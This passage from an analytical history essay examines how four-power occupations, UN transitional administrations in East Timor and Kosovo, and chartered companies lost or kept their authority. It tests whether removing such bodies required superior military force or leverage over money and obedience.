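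Raab, Figl and two colleagues negotiated in Moscow from 12 to 15 April. Raab tried to avoid the word "neutrality", asking whether it might upset the Western powers and delay the treaty. Molotov replied by citing what Dulles had said in Berlin. Adolf Schärf, the vice-chancellor, then said the Austrians understood that the two sides would agree on neutrality without publishing the agreement, and that the Austrian government would later propose neutrality to parliament as its own idea. Molotov accepted this but insisted that both delegations initial a written memorandum before the Austrians left.

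A few days later, Molotov read the terms to the American ambassador, who cabled them home in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Austria would declare permanent neutrality "of a similar type to that maintained by Switzerland" and buy back what the Soviet Union had taken over in eastern Austria. The Soviet Union would sign the treaty without delay, and all four armies would leave by the end of the year.

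| What Austria got back | What it agreed to pay |
|---|---|
| Factories and other property | $150 million in goods over six years |
| Oilfields and refineries | 10 million tons of crude oil over ten years |
| The Danube shipping company's assets in eastern Austria | $2 million |

These terms were better than Figl's offer in Berlin, which would have left much of the oil industry in Soviet hands. The Western powers had wanted the Soviet businesses gone because they feared that large foreign holdings would undermine Austria's independence. But they did not see the full memorandum until 29 April, according to the *Mitteilungen des Österreichischen Staatsarchivs* (1992), the journal of the Austrian State Archives. The memorandum caused trouble at once, because Austria had promised not to pass the recovered oil assets to foreign owners, and Western oil companies had claims of their own.

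The price was still small compared with what Austria had already paid. The economist Hans Seidel, whom Stourzh cites, puts the payments for the businesses and the oil at $299 million in 1955 dollars. Austria had paid $1,533 million during the ten years of occupation.

### Signature, withdrawal and neutrality

The foreign ministers of the four powers and Austria signed the treaty in Vienna on 15 May 1955. CVCE's *State Treaty for the Re-establishment of an Independent and Democratic Austria* (1955) required all five countries to ratify it, so any of the four powers could still have stopped it. All five had ratified it by 27 July, and the treaty then came into force and ended the agreement of 1946.

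All four armies had ninety days to leave. Their last troops were gone by 25 October, the ninetieth day, according to WordDisk's *Austrian State Treaty*, and Austria's parliament passed the neutrality law on the 26th.

The treaty does not mention neutrality. The Western powers insisted that Austria choose neutrality freely, because they did not want to set a precedent for imposing it on Germany. According to Country Studies, they also opposed a four-power guarantee of Austria's neutrality because they thought it would give the Soviet Union an excuse to intervene, and Moscow dropped the idea.

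Austria's parliament made neutrality a constitutional law in October. Until July, such a law had needed the four powers' written approval, but now only parliament had to approve it. The Soviet army had therefore left before Austria delivered the main thing Moscow had bargained for. Moscow did have the initialled memorandum, and it still had troops in neighbouring Hungary. The Warsaw Pact, the alliance it had signed with the communist states of eastern Europe on 14 May, gave it a new justification for keeping them there.

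Some of the treaty's restrictions lasted much longer than the occupation. The treaty banned political or economic union with Germany, with no end date. As late as the 1980s, Soviet diplomats used this ban to keep Austria out of the European Community, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *State Treaty*.

### Competing explanations of the Soviet decision

One explanation is that Moscow's real aim was to influence West Germany, which was about to join NATO. A free and neutral Austria might persuade West Germans that they could reunify Germany on the same terms. *From Non-alignment to Neutrality* (Gehler, 2005) collects evidence for this from diplomats' reports. After talks with a Soviet official, Figl was convinced that Moscow wanted to create an example for Germany and had proposals ready. When President Eisenhower spoke favourably of a belt of neutral states, Konrad Adenauer, the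 West German chancellor, warned him not to fall into a Soviet trap.

The timing makes this explanation less likely. The West German and French parliaments had approved West Germany's entry into NATO by the time Raab flew to Moscow, and West Germany joined before the ministers signed the Austrian treaty. Gehler himself thinks the Austrian example would have been more credible a year or two earlier. Moscow may have hoped to stir up opposition to German rearmament, but it probably did not give up its zone for that reason alone.

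A more modest version is that Moscow wanted to keep Austria itself out of NATO. On 8 April 1955, Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, gave this as the chief immediate motive, and *Soviet-Austrian relations 1945–1955* largely supports his view. NATO forces were moving troops and supplies between West Germany and Italy through western Austria, and the Western powers were quietly helping to arm Austrians in their zones. Once Austria was neutral, NATO traffic between Munich and Verona had to make a long detour.

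Other historians stress Khrushchev's wish for détente, a relaxation of tension with the West. The Western powers had made an Austrian settlement a condition for a summit, which took place in Geneva that July. Tito seems to have made a similar demand before he would repair relations with Moscow. Austria also fits a wider pattern, since the Soviet Union gave up naval bases in China and Finland in the same period. Khrushchev had a personal motive too. He was competing with Molotov for control of foreign policy, and that summer he used Molotov's resistance over Austria against him. *Sovjets "avspänningsoffensiv"*, a 1965 article in Svensk Tidskrift, argues that Moscow never meant détente to lead to concessions. That is hard to reconcile with the withdrawal of an army, though Moscow did get something in return.

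Finally, the Soviet zone may not have been worth keeping. The Austrian communists had lost badly in 1945, the occupation had made the public even more hostile to them, and most of the Soviet-run businesses had begun to lose money. The oil was still valuable, but Moscow kept much of it without running the wells. Judging by the total Stourzh cites for 1947 to 1955, it had been taking about 1.4 million tons a year out of Austria without paying. The new agreement gave it a million tons a year for the next ten years.

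These explanations are compatible, but some explain the timing better than others. In early 1954 the zone was already of little political use and Stalin's successors were already talking about peaceful coexistence, yet Molotov still refused to withdraw. Over the following year, NATO's members agreed to admit West Germany and Khrushchev became the dominant leader in Moscow. Those two changes are the most likely causes of the decision to leave. The zone's low value helps explain why Khrushchev could accept giving it up.

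### Why all four armies could go

As in Germany, nobody could have driven the Soviet army out. The Americans expected to be able to defend Austria for one day, according to an estimate Stourzh cites. The case is therefore further evidence against the battle reading of the superior-force condition. The supply reading does not fit well either, because nobody cut off the Soviet army's money or equipment. Obedience mattered only in that each army left when its government ordered it to. The difficulty had been getting four governments to give that order together.

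Each side had feared that the other would take over if it left. The treaty addressed this by giving all four armies the same deadline to leave, and neutrality was meant to keep either side from later gaining Austria as an ally. Each side could also think it had won. Adenauer considered the treaty a Soviet victory, while Eisenhower called it the Russians' biggest diplomatic defeat since the war.

The same solution would be harder to apply to a larger or more important country. Austria had about seven million people, lay at the edge of both blocs and was fairly calm. But the negotiations also affected how long the armies stayed. In 1954 Molotov made withdrawal depend on a German peace treaty, a matter Austria could not settle, and the armies remained. If Austria had accepted his terms, Soviet troops might have had a legal right to stay until 1990. The four powers later tied each army's departure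 to that of the other three, so each gained something by leaving.

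## Leaving East Timor and staying in Kosovo: United Nations administrations since 1999

In 1999 the United Nations Security Council created two missions whose heads could make a territory's laws and run its government, one in Kosovo in June and one in East Timor in October. The East Timor mission's mandate had an end date, and the mission handed over to an independent government on 20 May 2002. The Kosovo mission continues until the Council decides to close it. It has governed very little since 2008, but any permanent member of the Council can veto its closure, just as any of the four powers in Germany could prolong their joint authority.

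### How the two missions began

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975 and ruled it for almost twenty-four years. In a referendum that the United Nations ran on 30 August 1999, 78.5% of voters chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then burned much of the territory and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. An Australian-led force landed in September to stop the militias, and in October Indonesia's highest assembly gave up its claim to the territory. The Indonesians who had held most of the senior posts in the administration had fled.

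The UN Security Council voted unanimously on 25 October 1999 to set up its mission in East Timor, for an initial period ending on 31 January 2001 (United Nations, *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 1272 (1999), Council Authorizes Strength of 1,600 Police*, 1999). The resolution gave the mission "all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice" (UN Security Council, *S/RES/1272*, 1999). Sérgio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN official, exercised these powers as Transitional Administrator and could make, change or repeal any law. The mission could have up to 8,950 troops, 200 military observers and 1,640 police (Rutsch, *East Timor*).

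Kosovo was a province of Serbia, which together with Montenegro made up the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. Most of its people were ethnic Albanians. In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against the Albanians. It did so without the Council's permission. Yugoslavia then agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo and let international ones in. The Council adopted *Resolution 1244 (1999)* on 10 June by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. The resolution promised the people of Kosovo "substantial autonomy" within Yugoslavia and left the territory's final status to be decided later.

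Resolution 1244 created a civilian administration, the United Nations Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK), under a Special Representative appointed by the UN Secretary-General. It also created a separate NATO-led army, the Kosovo Force (KFOR), which the Special Representative did not command. The resolution was vaguer about UNMIK's powers than the one on East Timor was about its mission's, but in its first regulation UNMIK claimed all legislative and executive authority in Kosovo, including control of the courts, for the Special Representative.

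The two missions began with nearly the same powers, but only East Timor's future was settled. Its people had voted for independence and Indonesia had withdrawn its claim, so the mission was clearly there to prepare for it. In Kosovo, the Albanians wanted independence, Serbia refused it, and the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about it.

### Power without local checks

Jarat Chopra, a political scientist and the best-known critic of the East Timor mission, ran its district administration until he resigned in March 2000. He compared the Transitional Administrator to a pre-constitutional monarch. The Administrator made the laws, carried them out and appointed the judges, and no Timorese body could overrule him. Chopra also complained that officials in Dili, the capital, resisted sharing power even in small matters. They at first opposed a World Bank project to let elected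 village councils decide how to spend development grants.

In its first few months, the mission had a reasonable argument for not handing government posts to the main political organisation, a coalition of independence groups. No Timorese leader had won an election, so the mission might have been choosing the country's rulers before voters could. But this is a poor reason for opposing elected village councils, which would have given some Timorese a mandate.

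Kosovo had similar problems. UNMIK gave itself and KFOR immunity from the local courts, so a family whose land the soldiers had occupied could not sue to get it back. In 2000 UNMIK created an ombudsperson to hear complaints. The first ombudsperson, the Polish lawyer Marek Antoni Nowicki, reported in 2002 that UNMIK itself did not follow the rule of law. He could publish his findings but could not make the Special Representative act on them.

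The Secretary-General could replace either official at any time, and the Council could change their powers if its members agreed. The people the officials governed had no such control, and had to rely on the Council to take an interest.

### The transfer of power in East Timor

Vieira de Mello set up an advisory council in December 1999. Eleven of its fifteen members were Timorese, but he made the final decisions. In July 2000 he formed a cabinet of eight and gave half the posts to Timorese. United Nations officials kept finance, justice, police and political affairs. That December the Timorese cabinet members threatened to resign, complaining that they had titles but no real power.

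The Security Council extended the mission for a year on 31 January 2001, the day its first mandate ran out. In *Resolution 1338 (2001)*, the Council supported the mission's steps to involve the Timorese more directly. It also asked Vieira de Mello to keep handing over responsibilities until an independent government held all of them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council urges enhanced role of East Timorese on road to independence* (2001).

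On 30 August 2001 about 91% of voters turned out to elect an assembly that would write a constitution. Fretilin, the party that had led the resistance to Indonesia, won 55 of the 88 seats. In September an all-Timorese cabinet led by Mari Alkatiri of Fretilin took office, though Vieira de Mello kept the final say. The assembly finished the constitution in March 2002 and turned itself into the first parliament without another election, which let Fretilin keep its majority. In April voters elected Xanana Gusmão, a former guerrilla commander, as president.

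At the end of that March, the mission still had about 6,300 troops, 1,300 police, and 737 international and 1,745 local civilian staff. In January the Council had extended the mission's mandate once more, but only until 20 May, the date set for independence. The mission closed that day and was replaced by a smaller one with up to 5,000 troops and no power to make laws.

The mission left East Timor quickly mainly because the Timorese, Indonesia and every permanent member of the Council accepted independence. The end date did not force it out, since the Council moved that date twice. But the date did make the Council review the mission each January and ask what it had handed over. These reviews mattered to the Timorese ministers who were complaining about their lack of power, because the ministers had no vote in the Council but knew when it was about to decide and could make their case then.

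### The crisis of 2006

The last United Nations troops left East Timor in 2005. In early 2006 the government dismissed nearly 600 soldiers, more than a third of its army, after they deserted their barracks over alleged discrimination against men from the west of the country. In April and May soldiers, police and armed civilians fought one another in Dili. The city's police force collapsed, more than thirty people died and about 150,000 fled their homes. The government asked Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Portugal to send troops, and Alkatiri resigned as prime minister in June.

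In August the Council created a new mission with up to 1,608 police. The mission took over policing and gave it back to the Timorese one district at a time, finishing in March 2011. It closed on 31 December 2012.

Some people conclude from the crisis that the United Nations left too soon. The first mission created both the army and the police that fought each other, and it had little time to train them or define their roles. Chopra had already argued in 2002 that the state the mission was building would fail because the mission had not shared power with the people who would run it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a longer mission might have trained the police better but would also have delayed giving Timorese ministers real responsibility.

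The crisis is weaker evidence against end dates than it looks. The United Nations returned within months at the invitation of an elected government, and this time it ran the police rather than the whole country. The Council could correct a premature departure by sending a new mission, but it has had much more trouble closing a mission that some members think has lasted too long.

### Why one vote can keep the Kosovo mission open

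In Resolution 1244, the Security Council set up the two bodies for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Ending them therefore requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with none of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) voting against.

The same voting rule had the opposite effect in East Timor. If one permanent member had wanted to end the mission there in January 2001, it could have vetoed the extension and let the mandate expire, even if the other fourteen members wanted the mission to continue. In Kosovo today, one permanent member can keep the mission in place even if the other fourteen want to close it. A veto always favors the outcome that takes effect without agreement, which is why the unanimity rule in postwar Austria could help the Austrians govern themselves.

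Western governments had a recent reason to avoid renewal votes when they negotiated Resolution 1244. In February 1999 China had vetoed an extension for United Nations peacekeepers in Macedonia, which borders Kosovo, weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. Russia and China had both opposed NATO's bombing, and if the Kosovo mission had needed renewing after a year, either could have closed it with a veto. Resolution 1244 prevented this by continuing the mission unless the Security Council voted to end it.

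The drafters wanted to stop Russia or China from ending UNMIK by vetoing its renewal, but the protection they chose also lets either country veto its closure. This has mattered since 2008, because the United States now wants to close UNMIK, and Russia and China want to keep it.

Renewal votes also have a drawback for those who want a mission to continue. A country that dislikes the mission can use each vote to weaken it, or to get something unrelated, as China apparently hoped to do over Taiwan. The European Union's peacekeeping force in Bosnia, for example, needs a new Security Council mandate every year. In 2021 Russia let the renewal through only after the other members removed all mention of the international official who oversees Bosnia's peace agreement.

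For Gaza, the Council again set an end date. Resolution 2803, adopted in November 2025 with Russia and China abstaining, authorised a Board of Peace under President Trump and an International Stabilization Force until 31 December 2027. More than a year later, the force is only about to begin work there. Israel has approved a pilot deployment, and *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* (Cornwell, 2026) reports that up to 500 personnel will enter an area under Israeli military control. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's senior official for Gaza, blamed both Hamas and Israel for the delays, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026). The Board might outlast its mandate in Gaza because its charter does not limit it to the territory, as AFP's *Gaza peace board eyes next steps after Israel OKs pilot force* (2026) points out.

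### How UNMIK lost its powers

UNMIK began handing over domestic affairs to elected Kosovo institutions in 2001, but it kept final authority and put off the question of independence. In March 2004 Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and United Nations property across Kosovo, and nineteen people died. The riots persuaded many governments that the delay had become dangerous. In 2007 the UN's envoy, former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, recommended independence under international supervision. Russia would not accept this, so the Western powers stopped seeking a new resolution.

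Kosovo's leaders declared independence anyway on 17 February 2008. The United States, Britain and France recognised the new state within days. The constitution that took effect in June left no governing role for UNMIK, and Kosovo's parliament stopped sending its laws to the Special Representative for approval.

The Special Representative could have annulled the declaration of independence, as his predecessors had done with some earlier acts of the parliament, but he did not. The Council could not agree on what he should do, and the United Nations called itself neutral on whether Kosovo was a state. Someone would also have had to enforce the annulment, and most of the countries with troops in KFOR supported independence.

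The European Union took over much of UNMIK's remaining work on police, courts and customs that December. Its rule-of-law mission, EULEX, could investigate and try serious crimes itself until 2018. The Council approved the arrangement through a statement by its president, without a new resolution. EULEX still relies on that statement, according to the UN Secretary-General's *United Nations Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo* (2026). Serbia accepted EULEX because it would work within Resolution 1244 and take no position on Kosovo's independence.

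Serbia asked the UN General Assembly to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice on whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful. In July 2010 the Court held by ten votes to four that the declaration had broken neither general international law nor Resolution 1244. According to the encyclopedia article *UN Security Council Resolution 1244*, the Court reasoned that those who issued the declaration had acted as "representatives of the people of Kosovo", and so were not bound by the rules that UNMIK had made for the institutions of self-government.

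The dissenting judges found this unconvincing. The people who signed the declaration were mostly members of the parliament that UNMIK had set up, and they met in its chamber under its president. If they could escape the limits on their powers by describing themselves differently, those limits meant little. But the majority's reading fits the signatories' plain intention to act outside UNMIK's system. The Court did not decide whether Kosovo was a state, and it found that Resolution 1244 remained in force.

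UNMIK thus lost the power to govern even though no vote had ended its mandate. In most of Kosovo, local police and officials followed the new government. In the north, where Serbs were the majority, Serb police officers kept reporting to UNMIK. This split fits the obedience reading of the superior-force condition better than it fits the legal texts, because UNMIK kept authority only where local officials still wanted to answer to it.

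UNMIK's loss of power was not a rebellion in the usual sense, because UNMIK had been preparing to hand over power for years and the strongest members of NATO supported the people who took its place. Kosovo's leaders would have found it much harder to take over if KFOR had defended UNMIK's authority.

### What UNMIK still does

UNMIK now monitors and reports on relations between Kosovo and Serbia, supports human rights projects and tries to build trust between communities. It also coordinates other organisations' work, according to a United Nations budget document for 2025/26. Kosovo is not a member of the UN or Interpol, the international police organisation, so UNMIK passes messages to Interpol on Kosovo's behalf.

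The number of staff has fallen sharply. The figures below come from an April 2026 report by the UN's Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which reviews the mission's spending for the General Assembly.

| | Approved for 2025/26 | In post, 28 February 2026 | Proposed for 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian staff and volunteers | 356 | 219 | 310 |
| Police | 10 | 7 | 10 |
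| Military observers | 8 | 6 | 8 |

UNMIK's proposed budget for 2026/27 was $42.0 million, down from $46.0 million the year before. Since 1999, the UN has billed member states about $3.7 billion for the mission, and they have paid nearly all of it.

### The debates on closing it

For years the United States has called for UNMIK to close. In 2021 the American diplomat Jeffrey DeLaurentis told the Council that the mission had fulfilled its purpose, after KFOR had done more than UNMIK to calm a dispute over licence plates, according to Exit's *United States Call for Termination of UN Mission in Kosovo*. The United States pressed harder in October 2025, when its delegate described UNMIK as a "bloated" peacekeeping mission without peacekeepers. Kosovo's representative called it "a huge waste of UN money", while the Russian delegate "categorically" opposed cutting its staff or budget, according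 to the United Nations' *For Kosovo's Future, 'No Alternative' to Normalizing Relations between Belgrade, Pristina*.

The Council returned to the question in April 2026. The American delegate argued that other organisations already did the useful work, with KFOR keeping the peace, the European Union leading the talks between Kosovo and Serbia, and EULEX supporting the courts. The delegate added that "a mission that never ends is not a success story", according to the United Nations' *Kosovo* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. But the United States asked only for further cuts "until this council reaches agreement" on closure, admitting that it could not close the mission alone.

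Serbia's foreign minister, Marko Đurić, had told the same meeting that UNMIK was "indispensable" and should be stronger. He cited arrests, attacks on churches and a ban on Serbia's currency as signs that Kosovo's Serbs still needed protection. China asked the Council to give the mission enough money and political support. The Democratic Republic of the Congo warned against a hasty withdrawal.

The American case is strong about the mission's daily work. An office of about 220 people cannot protect Serbs from violence or reverse a decision by Kosovo's government. Đurić is more convincing when he says that Serbs have real grievances and that somebody neutral should report them. UNMIK's reports do this, though both governments also use them as an occasion to attack each other in New York.

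Serbia probably values the legal position that UNMIK preserves more than the mission itself. Resolution 1244 affirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty over Kosovo, and Serbia believes it inherited that claim. Ending the mission would suggest that the Security Council considered Kosovo's status settled. Russia and China, which do not recognise Kosovo, have the same reason to keep UNMIK, whatever its staff do.

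The Western members do not all agree with Washington. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records that Britain and Denmark wanted a strategic review of the mission, while France was prepared to keep it for as long as necessary. France links the mission's future to the talks between Kosovo and Serbia. Western governments also have to be careful with Resolution 1244, which gives KFOR its mandate. A badly drafted resolution closing the civilian mission could weaken the legal basis for KFOR's soldiers, whom the United States still considers useful.

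The positions had barely moved by October 2026. The United States again asked for the mission to be closed and Britain asked for a review, while France and China supported keeping it, according to Sufaj's *Përplasje mes fuqive të mëdha në OKB për Kosovën* (2026). Russia wanted to strengthen it, according to Newsmax Balkans' *Sednica SB UN o Kosovu* (2026). Even if the United States persuaded the rest of the Council, it would still need Russia and China to drop their objections.

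### Cutting the money instead

A large enough majority in the General Assembly could cut UNMIK to a handful of people without the Security Council. The Council has adopted no resolution on Kosovo since 1999, and Resolution 1244 does not set the number of staff. The Assembly sets it each year when it approves the budget, and no country has a veto there.

A shortage of cash has already shrunk UNMIK. By February 2026 member states owed the mission $48.8 million, more than its budget for the whole year, and it had borrowed $31.5 million from a reserve fund to keep going. It cut its civilian staff by 29% and dropped a quarter of its small projects, according to the Advisory Committee. These cuts didn't need a Security Council vote, so the supply reading of the superior-force condition explains them well.

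Pressure on the budget may not end the mission, though. The Committee still recommended approving all of the $42.0 million proposed for the next year. Even a mission with no money would keep its mandate, as the Control Council in Berlin did after it stopped meeting. If Serbia and Russia mainly want to preserve Resolution 1244, they could accept a very small office.

### Whose soldiers they were

The United Nations has no army, so the troops in East Timor came from countries such as Australia, Thailand, Portugal, Jordan and South Korea. They served under generals from the Philippines and then Thailand, but their own governments paid them, promoted them and could court-martial them. The United Nations reimbursed those governments about $1,000 a month for each soldier. Most contingents went home after six months or a year, and new ones replaced them only if their governments agreed.

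Vieira de Mello could give these troops orders through their commander, but he could not have used them to stay in power. If he had refused to hand over power in May 2002, the governments that had sent the troops would have told them to stop obeying him. He could not have paid them himself, and a Thai or Portuguese officer who followed him would have given up his own career and pension to save a foreign civilian's career. Even if a few battalions had stayed loyal, they would soon have run out of supplies, which came in by sea and air.

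The Special Representative in Kosovo was in a still weaker position because KFOR took its orders from NATO. The force had about 50,000 soldiers at first, many times the number of international police under UNMIK. But NATO could not stop governments from withdrawing their soldiers. Spain, which does not recognise Kosovo, announced in March 2009 that it would withdraw its roughly 600 soldiers, and its allies could only complain about the lack of warning.

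Russia withdrew its contingent from KFOR in 2003 but kept its veto over ending the mission, because the veto depends on its seat in the Security Council. In October 2026 Russia objected to KFOR's plans to adjust its troop numbers, according to Sufaj, but a veto cannot make a NATO government keep its soldiers in Kosovo. Russia can keep the legal mandate for an army there in force even if every country with troops in Kosovo withdraws them.

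Neither mission tried to keep its soldiers, so their obedience in a real dispute is untested. Such an attempt would have had little chance of success, because the soldiers' home governments controlled their pay, promotion, discipline and transport. Foreign governments had no such control over locally recruited police and soldiers. In Kosovo, most of the local police followed the new government in 2008. In East Timor, the men who fought in 2006 were Timorese, so no foreign government could order them home.

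## Did removal depend on a sovereign with superior force?

Of the ten bodies in the table below, only the United Nations mission in Kosovo still has its legal mandate. The last column counts years from the first serious attempt to restrict or end a body's powers, and some of the starting dates are debatable. The British South Africa Company, for example, lost command of its police in 1896, but its settlers did not formally claim its land until 1914. Counting from 1914 would give nine years instead of twenty-seven.

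| Body | Principal | Who commanded and paid its soldiers | Legal act that ended its rule | Price paid | Successor | Years from first serious attempt to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British East India Company | Crown and Parliament | Company paid; its officers served under a Crown general in Bengal | Act of Parliament, 1858 | Dividend of £630,000 a year until 1874, from Indian taxes | British government | 85 (1773–1858) |
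| Dutch East India Company | States General | Company | Decree of December 1795 | Debts of roughly 91 to 120 million guilders | Committee of the Batavian Republic | 14 (1782–1796) |
| Hudson's Bay Company | Crown | No army | Deed of surrender, 1869 | £300,000 and land | Canada | 3 (1867–1870) |
| Royal Niger Company | Crown | Company, with separate Crown troops nearby | Revocation of charter, 1900 | £865,000 and mineral royalties | British colonial government | Under 1 (1899–1900) |
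| British South Africa Company | Crown | Crown commanded from 1896; Company paid most of the cost | Settlement of 1923 | £3.75 million and mineral rights | Settler government in the south, Crown in the north | 27 (1896–1923) |
| Allied headquarters in Japan | United States, in practice | United States, with Japan bearing part of the cost | Peace treaty, in force 1952 | No cash; American bases stayed | Japanese government | 5 (1947–1952) |
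| Four-power authority in Germany | Four governments | Each government, for its own army | Two Plus Four Treaty, in force 1991 | 12 billion marks to the Soviet Union | United Germany | 44 (1947–1991) |
| Four-power authority in Austria | Four governments | Each government, for its own army | State Treaty, 1955 | Goods, oil and cash to the Soviet Union | Austrian government | 8 (1947–1955) |
| UN mission in East Timor | Security Council | Governments that sent troops, partly reimbursed by the UN | End of mandate, May 2002 | None | Elected government | 2.5 (1999–2002) |
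| UN mission in Kosovo | Security Council | NATO commanded; governments that sent troops paid | None | None | Kosovo's government, in practice | Unfinished (since 2007) |

### Could the principal have won a battle?

Under the battle reading of the superior-force condition, a principal can remove a body only if it could defeat that body's forces in battle. One clear exception refutes this, and the clearest is the Dutch East India Company. The government that dismissed the company's directors in 1796 had no way to fight the company's troops in Asia.

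The British East India Company is a less clear exception than its troop numbers suggest. In 1857 it employed about 45,000 British soldiers and more than 230,000 others, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny*. But by the time Parliament ended its rule, most of the Bengal Army was gone, and nearly 17,000 British troops had left for India since January 1858, according to Hansard.

The period from 1773 to 1853 is better evidence, because Parliament took away much of the Company's power even though it lacked the means to fight the Company in India. Distance also kept the Company's army away from Britain. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* quotes a complaint in Parliament in the early 1800s that only the remoteness of the Company's wealth stopped it from endangering "the stability of the state".

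The Soviet army was too strong for anyone to drive out of Germany or Austria, but it belonged to one of the governments in charge of the occupations and left on that government's orders. Its departure shows that a government may give up a position it could have held by force. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how to remove a body that refuses to leave.

### Did the companies fall because states grew stronger?

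In *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, Phillips and Sharman (2020) link the fate of the chartered companies to the strength of their home states. Around 1600, European rulers could not afford to conquer and govern distant places, so they gave sovereign powers to investors who would pay for it. From the mid-eighteenth century, the companies' wars and territories began to cost more than they earned. During the nineteenth century, states became able to run colonies themselves, with salaried officials chosen by examination. European governments tried chartering companies again late in that century, but most of the new ones failed within a few years or kept losing money.

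The companies lost power as their home states gained it, which seems to support the superior-force condition. But much of the state strength that Phillips and Sharman describe is the ability to replace a company rather than to defeat one. Parliament renewed the East India Company's right to govern in 1793, 1813 and 1833 partly because it had no other way to run India. The Dutch case fits the argument about cost but not the one about state strength, because the Batavian Republic was weaker than the state that had chartered the Dutch company.

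Phillips and Sharman also describe the effects of too much royal control. French kings promised investors a monopoly, control of management and security for their capital, then broke every promise. Their companies became so unattractive to investors that nobles could pay off fines by buying shares. A body that its principal can override at any time is easy to remove, but it may never attract the money and talent it needs.

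### Money, law and obedience

The idea that a principal can remove a body by cutting off what it needs explains well how the two East India Companies ended. Both had armies and tax revenue in Asia but still ran short of cash at home. According to a review in *Connections* of Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the chartered companies of the late nineteenth century depended on their home governments for money from the start.

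Supply explains less about the occupations, since nobody cut off the Soviet army's money in Germany or Austria.

The obedience reading holds that a body's soldiers and officials will change masters when the principal tells them to. Soldiers did not fight the principal to keep a body in power in any of the ten cases. This supports the reading less than it may seem to, because no body ordered its soldiers to fight. The Company's European soldiers refused a new master in 1859 even though their pay stayed the same.

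The principal's officers sometimes already held the senior commands before the change. An 1857 handbook, also called *The Government of India*, states that a general of the Queen's service led the Bengal Army and was also commander-in-chief in India. The South African Military History Society says the Company's troops had their own commander-in-chief, but the handbook is more specific and was written at the time. The transfer of 1858 therefore changed the Bengal officers' employer more than their chain of command.

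Supply and obedience together explain the cases in the table better than battle does. Supply also helped secure obedience, because soldiers are more likely to accept a new master who can keep paying them.

### The force behind the law

A defender of the superior-force condition can reply that nobody needed to fight because everyone knew who would win. The East India Company's directors obeyed acts of Parliament because they lived in England, where the state could seize their property or imprison them. The Dutch directors were in the same position. On this view, a loan with conditions or an expired charter works only because the state can enforce it.

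Much of this is true. A principal that could not coerce anyone would have struggled to enforce a statute against a determined board of directors. But holding a few dozen directors to the law takes far less force than defeating an army of 150,000 men on another continent. If "superior force" means only the power to arrest people at home, the condition holds for the companies, but it does not imply that a body with the stronger army is safe from removal.

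The Mughal emperor's failure to control the East India Company is a good test of whether removal required superior force, because he had a strong legal claim but little power to enforce it. Buckler (1922) argues in *The Political Theory of the Indian Mutiny* that the Company's authority in India came from the emperor's grants, not its English charter. On this view, the Company governed Bengal as his officer and wronged him by keeping his revenues after 1772. Buckler therefore regards the Company as the mutineer, and the soldiers who rebelled in 1857 as returning to their lawful sovereign.

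*Indian Antiquary Vol 52* (Temple, Edwardes and Aiyangar, 1923) published a sharp reply to Buckler, arguing that a government must be able to impose its will to be effective. The emperor had fought the Company twice, lost both times and then lived on its allowance. The reply is right that he lacked this power, though Buckler may well be right about his title. After 1765 the Company paid him 2.6 million rupees a year from the taxes of Bengal, but Warren Hastings stopped the payments when he moved to Delhi under Maratha protection. The emperor depended on the Company for money, so on the supply reading we would expect him to be unable to remove it.

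In 1857 the emperor briefly had an army too, when much of the Company's largest army went over to him. Ray and Chaudhuri describe the rebels as legitimists who wanted to restore his sovereignty. The Company still defeated him because Britain could send more troops. According to Haldar, Company officials then set up a court that tried him for treason and sentenced him to exile. Buckler quotes one of the charges, which was that he, "a subject of the British Government in India", had falsely declared himself sovereign.

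This case is the best evidence for the counter-argument. Two principals claimed authority over the same body, and a war settled the dispute. Winning over a body's soldiers may not be enough to remove it if a stronger power is willing to rescue it.

The Batavian Republic, however, managed to end the Dutch company, although it had no more hope than the emperor of defeating its company in Asia. The Dutch company's directors and creditors were mostly in the Netherlands, and it could not send out ships without public money. The emperor had no such hold on a company whose directors and shareholders were in London. The cases also differ because the Dutch company was already bankrupt and no foreign power tried to save it. Still, the comparison suggests that controlling what a company needs matters more than being able to defeat it in battle, since both governments were militarily weak and only the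 Republic had that control.

To remove a body that wanted to stay, a principal therefore needed leverage over the people who ran it or over something they could not do without, but not a stronger army. It also needed other powers to stay out or be too weak to save the body.

### One principal or several

Crown and Parliament could act together as one principal over the British companies, and the United States could do much the same in Japan. Parliament still took eighty-five years to end the East India Company's rule, mostly because for much of that time it wanted to control the Company rather than replace it. Once it decided to replace the Company in 1858, it did so within a few months.

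In Germany, Austria and Kosovo, several governments had to agree before the joint authority could end, so the date depended on the most reluctant of them. In Austria, three governments were ready to leave but waited years for the fourth.

Joint authorities do not always last longer, though. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004), a study of 24 military occupations since 1815, describes the Allied occupation of the Rhineland after the First World War. The Allies had agreed to stay for fifteen years, but they disagreed about the occupation's purpose. The Americans left in 1923, the British at the end of 1929 and the French in June 1930. A joint authority can end early if it depends on its members' continued participation. In Germany after 1945, the four powers' authority continued in law whether or not they took part. An early end is not always good, either. Edelstein counts the Rhineland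 occupation as a failure because Germany became a threat again.

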